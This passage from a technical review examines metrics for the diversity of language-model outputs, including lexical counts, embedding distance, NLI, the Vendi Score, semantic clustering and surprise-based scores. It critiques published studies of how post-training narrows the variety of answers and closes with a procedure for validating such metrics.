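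In stories, every model was less varied than the human writers on all three measures. In dialogue, the models had more varied words and meanings than the human text, which came from scripted everyday conversations for learners of English. The summaries show most clearly that word counts can mislead, because all six models used more varied wording than the human summarizers but had less varied meanings. Overall, the correlation between lexical and semantic diversity was −0.14, so one was practically no use for predicting the other.

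Guo and colleagues also found that, for stories, the instruction-tuned models had higher lexical diversity than their base models but lower syntactic and semantic diversity. Karouzos and colleagues report a similar split in Olmo 3, where lexical scores held steady or rose while semantic diversity fell. An evaluator who measured only lexical diversity could conclude that post-training had not reduced diversity. Raising the sampling temperature increased the lexical diversity of stories but had no consistent effect on their semantic diversity.

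One explanation they suggest is that stricter filtering of the base model's training data reduces diversity. They say that Qwen2.5, whose developers filtered only for quality, wrote more diverse stories on all three measures than Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and OLMo, whose developers also filtered for privacy and safety. But only their semantic scores fit that claim. Gemma-2 scored higher than Qwen2.5 on lexical diversity (56.2 against 56.0) and syntactic diversity (57.6 against 55.5), and Llama-3.1 was also slightly ahead on syntactic diversity. Even a consistent pattern would be weak evidence, since these models differ in much more than filtering.

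Word counts can also overstate how well a remedy works. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) added a reward for unfamiliar word choices to ordinary RLHF. They measured within-prompt diversity by sampling ten answers to each of 2,000 prompts. With Google's Gemma-2B on an instruction-following dataset, RLHF lowered distinct-n, averaged over n from 1 to 5, from 0.186 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.169. The new method raised it to 0.190, and EAD and Self-BLEU also recovered fully. But RLHF had also raised the average cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings from 0.677 to 0.767, and the new method lowered it only to 0.731, recovering about 40% of the diversity lost by that measure. The comparison isolates preference optimization from earlier training, but the preference data was not specifically about safety.

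The size of a loss also depends on the score. On a summarization dataset, RLHF lowered the same model's distinct-n by 47%, from 0.404 to 0.213, but its EAD by only 13%, from 0.844 to 0.735. The length correction alone can't explain this gap, because with V = 30,522, ten summaries would need to total about 50,000 words for EAD to be twice distinct-n. Sun and colleagues probably computed the two scores differently in other ways too, perhaps in how they pooled the answers or set the vocabulary size. Percentage losses on different scores are therefore not comparable.

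### What word counts can catch

Counting is still a good way to find stock phrases, templates and verbatim repetition. An evaluator can easily verify that a long phrase recurs across unrelated answers by reading them. Deshpande and colleagues looked for repeated pairs of parts of speech in 20,000 stories and found that the openings were especially repetitive across prompts, so they had the models redraft each story.

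Compression is also faster to compute than pairwise scores. Shaib and colleagues estimated that Self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours on about 50,000 instructions, so they used compression and self-repetition to compare five instruction datasets. Unnatural Instructions, which its creators produced with almost no human labour, was the most repetitive, with a compression ratio of 4.19, while the other four ranged from 2.58 to 3.12. It was still the most repetitive when they equalized length and dataset size.

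Word counts also work when each answer is a single word, because a different word is then a different answer. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) used a psychological test in which people name words that begin with a given letter. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 different words with a distinct-1 of 0.13, so each word came up almost eight times on average. No model was nearly as varied as the human participants.

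## Measuring the spread of meaning across samples

Three versions of "time flows like water" scored as more varied on both Distinct-n and Self-BLEU than a set with two separate ideas. To avoid that mistake, an evaluator has to compare what the answers mean. Every method for doing so relies on a second model, so the score depends on that model as well as on the answers. The model may turn texts into numbers, classify whether two texts agree, or predict one text from another.

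### Embedding distance

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The mean embedding distance of n answers to a prompt is the average over all pairs,

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), with the sum over pairs i < j,

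where eᵢ is the vector of answer i. Karouzos and colleagues compute it with all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose sentence-embedding model. For programming tasks they add a second version with an embedding model for code.

Answers to the same prompt share a topic, so the distances between their embeddings are usually small. A distance also means little by itself, because another embedding model would give a different value for the same answers. Answers that contradict each other can still have similar embeddings. For example, "The tax reduced poverty" and "The tax did not reduce poverty" would probably get similar vectors because they share nearly every word.

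### Contradiction between answers

A natural-language-inference (NLI) model is better suited to finding disagreement. It takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second (if the first is true, the second must be), contradicts it, or does neither. An evaluator runs it on pairs of answers and counts contradiction as diversity and entailment as sameness. Karouzos and colleagues do this with roberta-large-mnli, following work by Stasaski and Hearst. On their scale, a score above 1.0 means contradictions outweigh entailments.

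Embedding distance and NLI scores can diverge sharply. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the Olmo 3 Think model had lost 78% of the base model's embedding distance after fine-tuning, but its NLI score stayed above 1.0, while the Instruct model's fell below. Think's answers had become alike in topic and phrasing but still contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinion or just incoherence.

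Contradictions between samples can also come from errors. When they made the Think model answer school mathematics problems without reasoning first, its embedding distance hardly changed, but its NLI score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 and its accuracy fell. They attribute the rise to varied wrong answers, which is plausible because changing one number in a solution creates a contradiction but leaves most of the text the same.

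NLI scores are harder to interpret for fiction. Both finished models scored above 1.0 on WritingPrompts, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stories were still logically distinct. But two versions of the same plot also contradict each other if the heroes have different names.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology, the effective number of species. A forest with two equally common species has an effective number of 2. If one of the two species makes up 99% of the trees, the effective number is only 1.06. Ecologists compute it as the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. Answers don't come sorted into species, so Friedman and Dieng use the similarities between them instead:

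1. Write the similarity of every pair of answers into an n × n matrix K, with ones on the diagonal.
2. Divide K by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. They are never negative and they sum to one, so they can serve as shares.
4. Compute VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), counting 0 · log 0 as 0.

The similarity function must be positive semidefinite so that no eigenvalue is negative. Cosine similarity meets this condition. When the answers fall into groups, with identical answers within each group and zero similarity between groups, the non-zero eigenvalues are the fractions of answers in each group.

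Take four answers that form two identical pairs with nothing in common. The non-zero eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is log 2, and the Vendi Score is 2. Of the six pairs of answers, two have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, so the mean distance is 4/6, or 0.67. Other sets of four work the same way:

| Four answers | Non-zero eigenvalues | Vendi Score | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
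| All identical | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| All unrelated | 0.25 four times | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Friedman and Dieng point out that average distance becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. If 16 answers form 2, 4 or 8 equal groups, the Vendi Score equals the number of groups, while the mean distance is 0.53, 0.80 or 0.93. Going from 4 groups to 8 therefore doubles the Vendi Score but raises the mean distance by only a sixth.

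Average distance also ignores how features combine. Suppose four stories are each set at sea or in a city and end with a wedding or a funeral. The similarity of two stories is the fraction of these two features they share. In one set, two sea stories end with weddings and two city stories end with funerals. In another, each of the four combinations occurs once. The mean distance is 0.67 for both sets, but the Vendi Score is 2.0 for the first and 2.83 for the second.

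With real embeddings, the "effective number" can understate how many different answers there are, because even different answers have similarities far above zero. Karouzos and colleagues report that the average score, with 16 answers per prompt, fell from about 3.4 for the Olmo 3 base model to about 1.8 for the finished models. If every pair of 16 answers were 0.32 apart, the base model's average distance, the Vendi Score would be only about 4.1, even if a reader found all 16 different, so a score of 3.4 doesn't mean three or four kinds of answer. On GSM8K the finished models scored about 1.3, which Karouzos and colleagues take to mean that 16 samples carry essentially no more semantic diversity than one. This conclusion is too strong, because two methods of solving the same problem share most of their vocabulary and may have similar embeddings. The score also depends on the number of samples,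 as a count of different answers does.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores, one for each order of ecologists' Hill numbers. Higher orders give more weight to common answers. For three identical answers and one unrelated, the score of order 2 is 1/(0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6, compared with 1.75 for the ordinary score. A low order is better for an evaluator who cares about rare answers.

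In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 measures and tested them on three components of diversity: how many categories a set contains (variety), how evenly items are spread over them (balance) and how far apart the categories are (disparity). In the table above, the two identical pairs and the three-to-one split differ only in balance. For each component, the researchers used simulated vectors and Wikipedia text to build sequences of datasets in which only that component increased, then checked whether each measure rose with it. Mean pairwise distance is the most common choice, but several alternatives beat it on all three components. Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, did best overall.

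This is a good reason to report another measure alongside mean distance, but Su and colleagues used datasets of 10,000 items each, and the ranking might differ for ten answers to one prompt. They also found that researchers use the same name for different calculations, such as "Remote-Clique" for both the sum and the mean of pairwise distances, so a paper should include its formula.

### Grouping answers by meaning

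Clustering replaces degrees of similarity with a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced one such measure, semantic entropy, in 2023. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, implements a version of it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to a question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if an NLI model judges that each entails the other.
3. Compute −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

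If seven of ten sampled answers share one meaning and the other three share another, their semantic entropy is 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten meant different things. The exponential of semantic entropy equals the Vendi Score when similarity is 1 between answers with the same meaning and 0 between all others.

Requiring entailment in both directions is strict, because an extra detail can make two answers count as different when a reader would consider them the same. For example, "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris", but "Paris" does not entail "Paris, on the Seine".

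In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) used a looser rule. Two answers count as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and kept 100 for testing. To group a new set, the program compares each answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one. The score, distinct_k, is the number of groups among k answers and is unrelated to distinct-n.

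Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of the benchmark's prompts and selected the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, eight of the researchers each named a different car, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Across the benchmark, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers in ten samples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B 6.74. Newer models have since replaced all three. The researchers note that larger models in a family often vary less. In the Gemma 2 family, for example, the average fell from 5.66 for the smallest model to 3.03 for the largest, but GPT-4o varied more than GPT-4o mini. All 20 models tested were aligned, so the results don't show how much variety post-training removed.

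A second score, utility, also accounts for quality. A reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and an answer that repeats an earlier one scores zero. Each answer counts 0.8 times as much as the one before it, because some users stop asking for more. Ten different perfect answers would score 10, while the same perfect answer given ten times would score 2.2. Llama-3.2-1B scored only 2.81 despite the variety of its answers.

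The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79% in one place and 71% in another. Errors at this rate can distort the count considerably. If the classifier made independent mistakes on one comparison in five, ten equivalent answers would form about two groups on average, and ten different answers would form only about five and a half. The real errors can't follow exactly this pattern, since Llama-3.2-1B averaged more than five and a half groups, but classifier errors could easily produce a small gap between two models.

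### How much the grouping rule decides

The single-cluster rate is the share of prompts for which all sampled answers fall into one cluster. It is the main measure of homogenization in a preprint by Liu, an independent researcher. Liu sampled ten answers of at most 40 tokens to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The answers formed a single cluster for 40% of the questions when Liu grouped them by overlap in wording, and for 79% when Liu grouped them by embedding similarity. For 322 questions, grouping by wording produced several clusters but grouping by embeddings produced only one.

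Liu interprets the gap as hidden repetition, with the model varying its wording but not its meaning. This is probably right for some questions. Asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model answered ten times that they pass through harmlessly. But the rate also depends heavily on the threshold for merging answers, as the results for 200 of the questions show:

| Grouping rule | Single-cluster rate |
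|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions (three NLI models) | 6.0–9.0% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 18.0% |
| Wording overlap of at least 0.4 | 28.5% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.85 | 71.5% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.70 | 95.5% |

An evaluator could therefore report almost any figure from 6% to 95% for the same model. These thresholds come from the preprint's appendix. In its main text, the single-cluster rate rises as the threshold gets stricter, which is impossible for a fixed set of answers because a stricter threshold can only split clusters.

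Liu also compared two embedding models on answers by Mistral-7B-Instruct to 50 questions. At a threshold of 0.85, one model put the answers in a single cluster for 78% of the questions and the other for 92%. At 0.90, the figures were 14% and 52%. The correlation between the two models' cluster counts per question was only 0.033. Counts vary little when nearly every question has a single cluster, which leaves little to correlate. Still, the result is better read as a warning, because a researcher who wanted to know which questions had collapsed would get different answers from the two models. Liu instead treats it as independent confirmation, since both models found high rates in different ways.

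The most useful result compares Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with its own base model on the same 200 questions. When answers were grouped by wording overlap, all the samples for a question fell into a single cluster on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the aligned model. The average number of clusters fell from 9.26 to 3.58. Because the grouping rule was the same for both models, the direction of the difference is more credible than either rate. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

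The effect was far smaller in other model families:

| Aligned model | Single-cluster rate | Average clusters in 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Zephyr-7B | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Mistral-7B has a rate of 1.0% here on the wording measure, which the preprint defines by shared pairs of letters, compared with 78% and 92% with the two embedding models. In another test on Mistral-7B, with 30 questions, the reported rate on the wording measure was 63.3% at a threshold of 0.6. The 1.0% comes from a looser threshold of 0.4, which should give a higher rate, so the two tests probably used different measures.

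The single-cluster rate also depends on answer length. On 50 questions, Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 32% to 10% when Liu raised the limit from 40 tokens to 100, and to 8% at 200 tokens. The headline figures therefore describe very short answers. Raising the temperature reduced the rate proportionally less, from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5 in a test with five samples per question.

Liu blames preference optimization more than supervised fine-tuning because Zephyr's single-cluster rate rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% (3 of 200 questions) after fine-tuning and 4.0% (8 of 200) after DPO. The average number of clusters doesn't support singling out DPO. In Zephyr, it fell by almost the same amount at both stages, from 9.28 to 8.63 to 8.01. In Tulu 3, it fell from 9.46 to 9.02 with fine-tuning and recovered to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning.

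Refusals can also raise the single-cluster rate, since ten refusals in the same words form one cluster. Liu did not filter them out, although these models seldom refused TruthfulQA questions. Evaluations of safety training should count refusals separately, or a model that correctly refuses dangerous requests will appear to have lost variety.

### When every sample agrees

Clusters also matter for detecting errors. Many methods estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times, on the theory that its answers will vary if it hasn't learned the correct one. High semantic entropy therefore indicates a likely mistake. But if all the samples agree, the entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong, so the method can't distinguish a correct answer from a misconception that the model repeats every time.

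Liu measures this with AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one, with ties counting as half. Within the single-cluster questions every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. A better NLI model or embedding can't change this if all the samples actually mean the same thing.

Token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token while it writes one answer, doesn't depend on the samples disagreeing. It scored 0.603 on the same questions. Over all 790 questions, token entropy scored 0.599 and semantic entropy about 0.55, so neither reliably detects errors on this test.

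The preprint goes too far in attributing semantic entropy's poor performance entirely to homogenization. With NLI grouping, only 6–9% of the 200 questions had a single cluster, yet semantic entropy still scored about 0.51. Something else must have gone wrong on the other questions. Perhaps strict entailment separated answers that differed only in harmless details. Running the same detector on a base model and its aligned version would directly test whether it works better when the samples vary more.

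Liu also argues that DPO preserves token entropy while collapsing the variety of answers. In Zephyr, however, token entropy fell to 66% of the base model's level while the average number of clusters fell only to 86%.

### Progressive conditional surprise

Khoriaty and colleagues measure how well a base model can predict one answer after reading the others, which requires neither embeddings nor clusters. If the answers repeat each other, the earlier ones make the next one easier to predict. This captures repeated plots, formats or stock endings without anyone having to specify them in advance.

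Surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of a probability, in bits, so a token with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits. The base model doesn't write anything. The program gives it the prompt followed by all n answers, labelled "Response A", "Response B" and so on, and records the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. For the answer in position k, it adds up the surprise and divides by the answer's length in bytes:

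aₖ = −log₂ θ(rₖ | p, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁) / length of rₖ,

where θ is the base model, p the prompt and r₁ to rₙ the answers. The order of the answers affects the result, so the program repeats this for many random orders, typically 25 to 100, and averages. The last value, aₙ, is the surprise that remains after the base model has read all the other answers.

To get the final score, the program multiplies aₙ by the coherence term that penalizes unpredictable text, C = 2^(−h), where h is the average surprise per byte when the base model reads each answer on its own. These are results for artificial sets of ten answers, with Qwen2.5-3B as the base model:

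| Set | Surprise of first answer | Surprise of last answer | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Several kinds of text, such as recipes, poems and code | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Random characters | 7.18 | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

The paraphrases become predictable much faster than the mixed texts, and coherence keeps the random characters from scoring highest. An embedding-based score still agreed better with human diversity labels.

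The score can fall without any increase in repetition, because plainer prose also lowers it. If seeing some answers didn't help the base model predict the others, aₙ would equal h and the score would be about h · 2^(−h). That gives 0.46 for answers with 0.8 bits of surprise per byte, and 0.35 for plainer answers with 0.5. Post-training that only made the prose plainer could therefore lower the score by almost a quarter. Comparing the first and last values of the curve separates the two effects, because plainer prose lowers both while repetition lowers only the last. Khoriaty and colleagues likewise recommend showing the whole curve.

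The number of answers must also be the same for every model under comparison, because surprise keeps falling as the base model is given more examples, without settling at a final value, even when the answers are varied. The choice of base model can also change the shape of the curve for the same answers. When Khoriaty and colleagues gave GPT-2 one kind of text, such as a haiku, it became worse on average at predicting another kind, such as a recipe, whereas Qwen2.5-3B became slightly better.

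## Checking a metric against human judgement and answer quality

Metrics can score the same answers differently, so an evaluator needs a way to tell which to trust. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) tested metrics on sets of answers whose diversity they had deliberately varied. They measured the Spearman correlation between each metric's scores and the setting that controlled diversity. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if the metric puts the sets in the intended order and near 0 if its order is unrelated.

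### Varying temperature and varying content

In the temperature test, language models generated sets of ten answers at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. A good metric should give higher scores to sets from higher temperatures.

In the content test, a crowd worker first wrote five answers that differed as much as possible, then chose one and rephrased it five times, keeping the content but changing the wording. A good metric should score the first set higher than the second. Both tests covered three tasks: ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a sentence from its first three words. The content test had 100 sets of each kind per task.

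These are the correlations for two word- or token-based metrics, an embedding model called Sentence-BERT, and human raters:

| | Temperature: stories | Temperature: replies | Temperature: sentences | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
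| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human raters | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n did best on the temperature test and worst on the content test. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the wording of a model's answers and has less effect on their meaning. Raising the temperature can also garble the text. One story generated at a temperature of 1.1 ends "He is glad that he finally shaavoided his chest hair", and a metric can do well on this test just by responding to broken words. The temperature test can identify a metric that barely responds to anything, but it's a poor way to choose between metrics.

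The human raters were closer to perfect on the content test than the table suggests. Each set is either high or low in diversity, so even a metric that separated the two perfectly, with no tied scores, would have a correlation of only about 0.87. Accuracy is easier to interpret than correlation. With the best cutoff, human ratings sorted 95% of the story sets correctly, Sentence-BERT 90% and distinct-n 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. On replies, the gap between human raters and Sentence-BERT was only two percentage points.

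The workers were supposed to vary their wording in both kinds of set, so distinct-n should have performed close to chance. It did better because people who say different things nearly always use different words. Tevet and Berant therefore built a harder test from about 6,000 sets. They sorted the sets by distinct-n, cut the list into groups of 40 and drew equal numbers of high- and low-diversity sets from each group. In the resulting sets, about 3,000 in all, distinct-n had almost no correlation with content diversity. On samples of 200 sets per task, human raters scored between 0.70 and 0.84 and Sentence-BERT between 0.60 and 0.75.

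This is good evidence for preferring embeddings to word counts when meaning matters. But each set had only five answers, most of them a single sentence, so the results may not apply to sets of ten long stories.

### Collecting human ratings

In pilot studies with graduate students, Tevet and Berant found that raters confuse quality with diversity and give low diversity scores to sets of varied but poor answers. If a base model's answers are worse than those of its aligned version, this bias could lead raters to underestimate the diversity of the base model's answers, and therefore how much diversity was lost in post-training.

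To separate quality from diversity, each rater first scored the quality of one answer in the questionnaire, and then judged diversity with instructions to ignore quality. Before rating, raters had to write their own answer to the prompt, which ensured that they had read it. Sets of more than ten answers were too hard for them to judge.

Rating a whole set worked better than rating the similarity of every pair. On replies in the temperature test, whole-set ratings had a correlation of 0.81 and cost $360, while pairwise ratings had a correlation of 0.74 and cost $1,120. The advantage might differ on the content test, where Tevet and Berant did not try pairwise ratings. They settled on 200 sets with ten ratings each, the smallest numbers at which their results looked stable.

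Asking raters specifically about content was not consistently better than asking them about diversity in general. When raters judged only the variety of wording, their scores for replies still correlated at 0.56 with the content labels. Either the wording also differed between the two kinds of set, or the raters could not ignore the content.

### A rerun with the surprise metric

In 2026, Khoriaty and colleagues tested their metric, which uses the probability a base model assigns to each answer given the others, on the same data. With the best cutoff, it sorted between 63% and 85% of the sets correctly, depending on the task and the version of the dataset. Sentence-BERT sorted more sets correctly in all nine comparisons, by 3 to 17 percentage points. These results may overstate the metric's accuracy, because the researchers chose its formula after seeing how it performed on the whole benchmark.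 Replacing the 3-billion-parameter base model with one of 30 billion made the results slightly worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, although the researchers treat that finding as preliminary.

Khoriaty and colleagues also found a confound in the data. In the harder test, low-diversity story endings were more surprising to the base model than high-diversity ones, even when its context contained no other answers (1.15 against 0.98 bits per byte). They attribute this to the workers, who tended to choose a specific or dramatic ending to rephrase. One low-diversity set, about a basketball game, begins with "He scored winner." Rephrasing may also be partly responsible, because someone who has to say the same thing five times soon runs out of natural ways to say it.

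A confound like this lets a metric succeed for the wrong reason. The surprise metric's coherence term depends on each answer separately, so it can't detect whether the answers resemble each other. Yet on these stories, that term alone sorted 64% of the sets correctly, about the same as the full metric's 63%. The full metric had a higher correlation (0.32 against 0.25), but part of its success came from oddly worded paraphrases.

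### Counting only good answers

To keep poor answers from counting as diversity, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a score they call effective semantic diversity:

effective diversity = different meanings among valid answers / all sampled answers.

Suppose a base model and an aligned model each produce 32 samples. The base model gives 8 valid answers, all with different meanings, and the aligned model gives 28 valid answers with 14 different meanings. The aligned model has the higher effective diversity, 0.44 (14/32) against 0.25 (8/32). Among valid answers only, the base model is more diverse, because half of the aligned model's valid answers are repeats.

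Effective diversity measures how much usable variety someone gets from a fixed number of samples, and diversity among valid answers measures how narrow the model's good answers are. An evaluation should report both, along with the share of valid answers. Karouzos and colleagues similarly separate the errors that training removed from the narrowing of correct answers in Olmo 3. The effort of checking answers also matters. If a program can test each answer automatically, a user can sample the base model 112 times to get 28 valid answers, which may well have more than 14 meanings. A person who has to read every draft would probably prefer the aligned model.

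Shypula and colleagues measured this in code without using a language model as judge. They took 108 programming-competition problems and removed the goal from each, leaving a description of the input, an example and the function name, so a model could write any function that accepted that input. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs as equivalent if all their outputs matched. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem in each of three prompt styles. The models were versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 at two sizes each, including the Tulu models, whose developers released separate checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimization.

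The study reports differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.8 is conventionally large. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning lowered embedding-based diversity (d = −2.29) but raised effective diversity (d = 2.49). Among valid programs only, those from the models trained with reinforcement learning were less varied (d = −3.12), so these models had higher effective diversity only because many more of their programs worked. DPO's gain in effective diversity was much smaller (d = 0.39) and not statistically significant.

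There are three reasons to treat the code result with caution:

- The standard for validity is very low. A function that returns its input unchanged would pass.
- The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning covers only three reinforcement-learning models, all from the Tulu 3 family. With three prompt styles each, they make nine pairs. The reported p-value of 0.004 is the lowest that nine pairs can give, but it treats the pairs as independent.
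- A second version of the score, which averages over pairs, counts a working program and a broken one as different. If 16 of 32 programs are identical and the rest crash, this version gives 0.52, the same as for 32 working programs split evenly between two meanings. The paper's main text suggests that this version produced the headline results, while its appendix suggests that most experiments used the simple count. The problem does not affect the comparison among valid programs.

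For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini judge quality and similarity. The effective diversity of two stories is the product of their quality scores and one minus their similarity. They report a large advantage for reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning here too (d = 2.76), but the raw scores in the appendix don't show one. These are the averages for the Llama 3.1 base models and the Tulu 3 models built on them, over two sizes and three prompt styles, with all scores out of 100:

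| Model | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 41 | 69 | 12.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 60 | 57 | 19.4 |
| After DPO | 89 | 29 | 18.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90 | 27 | 18.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning increased effective diversity considerably. Preference optimization then raised quality but lowered diversity, and the two changes roughly cancelled out, so it brought no further gain in effective diversity. Meta's own chat models scored below their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons. The chat models' judged quality was also often surprisingly low, possibly because of a problem with the prompt format.

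The evidence that preference-tuned models produce more useful variety than base models after quality filtering is therefore stronger for code than for stories. But for both, an unfiltered comparison with the base model exaggerates the loss of useful variety. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety training. An evaluator who applies the method to a safety intervention should count refusals of harmless prompts as invalid answers, so that excessive refusal lowers the score.

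### One broad answer or several different ones

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) offer another reason why the loss may look worse than it is. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, they argue that an aligned model often combines in one response the information that a base model spreads over several. They call variety across samples distributional pluralism. Overton pluralism, named after the range of views that a society considers acceptable, means presenting several reasonable views in a single answer.

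They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. Each model answered every question five times. To measure similarity, they divided the number of word stems that two answers share by the number that occur in either:

| | Base, controversial | Chat, controversial | Base, open-ended | Chat, open-ended |
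|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between answers | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 2.21 | 4.78 | 3.08 | 4.94 |
| Average length | 37 | 412 | 149 | 552 |

The chat model's answers were much more alike than the base model's, but also much longer and, according to GPT-4, more helpful. To check whether the chat model had lost useful information, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how fully the chat model's answer covered each base-model answer to the same open-ended question. When the chat model left something out, GPT-4 usually rated the base-model answer as unhelpful.

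On the controversial questions, the base model mostly argued either yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides. The chat model's stance was also more consistent across its five samples. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that distributional pluralism fell and claim only that Overton pluralism rose.

Their argument is convincing for someone who asks a question once and wants an overview. The evidence that nothing useful disappeared is weaker. GPT-4 judged both coverage and helpfulness, and as an aligned model it may undervalue a blunt or unconventional answer for the same reasons the chat model stopped giving it. Five samples would also miss most of the base model's rare answers, which are the most likely to disappear.

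A response can also cover both sides without arguing either one well. A balanced summary may mention an unpopular position in half a sentence, while a base model sometimes makes the whole case for it.

For many uses, one broad answer can't replace several different ones. A novelist who wants five openings needs five separate drafts, and a programmer whose first solution fails needs another complete program rather than a sentence that mentions an alternative. Lake and colleagues excluded coding, rewriting and summarization from their open-ended questions, and they did not test fiction. A broad answer also doesn't restore variety between users, since a thousand people who ask for gift ideas could all receive the same list of eight.

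An evaluator can measure variety both within and across answers by listing the ideas in each answer and counting how many different ones have appeared after one answer, two answers and so on. Suppose every answer from the aligned model contains the same eight ideas, while each answer from the base model contains two, few of which recur. The aligned model is ahead after one answer, but the base model may overtake it after five. Longer answers have more room for ideas, so the evaluator should also plot the count against the number of words read. Effective diversity doesn't distinguish an answer with one idea from an answer with eight, because it treats each answer as having a single meaning.

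### Validating a metric on planted sets

Before using a metric to compare models, an evaluator can test it on planted sets, whose diversity is known because someone constructed them. The tests above suggest the following procedure:

1. **Build sets from the intended kind of text.** For stories of 500 words, the planted sets should contain stories of 500 words. Include sets of paraphrases and sets with two, four and eight different ideas, all with the same number of answers. Khoriaty and colleagues did something similar with short pieces about rain in up to ten formats, and the surprise that remained at the end rose with the number of formats.
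2. **Remove accidental differences.** Choose at random which answer to paraphrase, and have someone reword the varied answers too, so that rewording affects both kinds of set. Then match the sets on length and distinct-n.
3. **Add bad answers.** Include scrambled text, off-topic replies and sets that mix good answers with broken ones. In Khoriaty and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-3B, a mixture of coherent and incoherent answers scored 0.41, more than twice as much as a varied set of coherent ones.
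4. **Try measures that can't detect diversity.** If average length or the quality of individual answers can separate the planted sets, the sets still contain a confound.
5. **Get human ratings for a sample.** Use whole sets of at most ten answers, and ask about quality separately.
6. **Test the metric on both models' writing.** Take sets of answers from the base model and from the aligned model, and replace half of each set with paraphrases of one answer. The score should fall in both cases. If it hardly moves for one model, the metric is not sensitive enough to that model's style.
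7. **Fix the formula and any cutoff, then use new sets for the final check.** An evaluator who chooses them on the same sets that provide the final accuracy will overestimate how well the metric works.

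## Finding where in training the variety was lost, and whether it can be recovered

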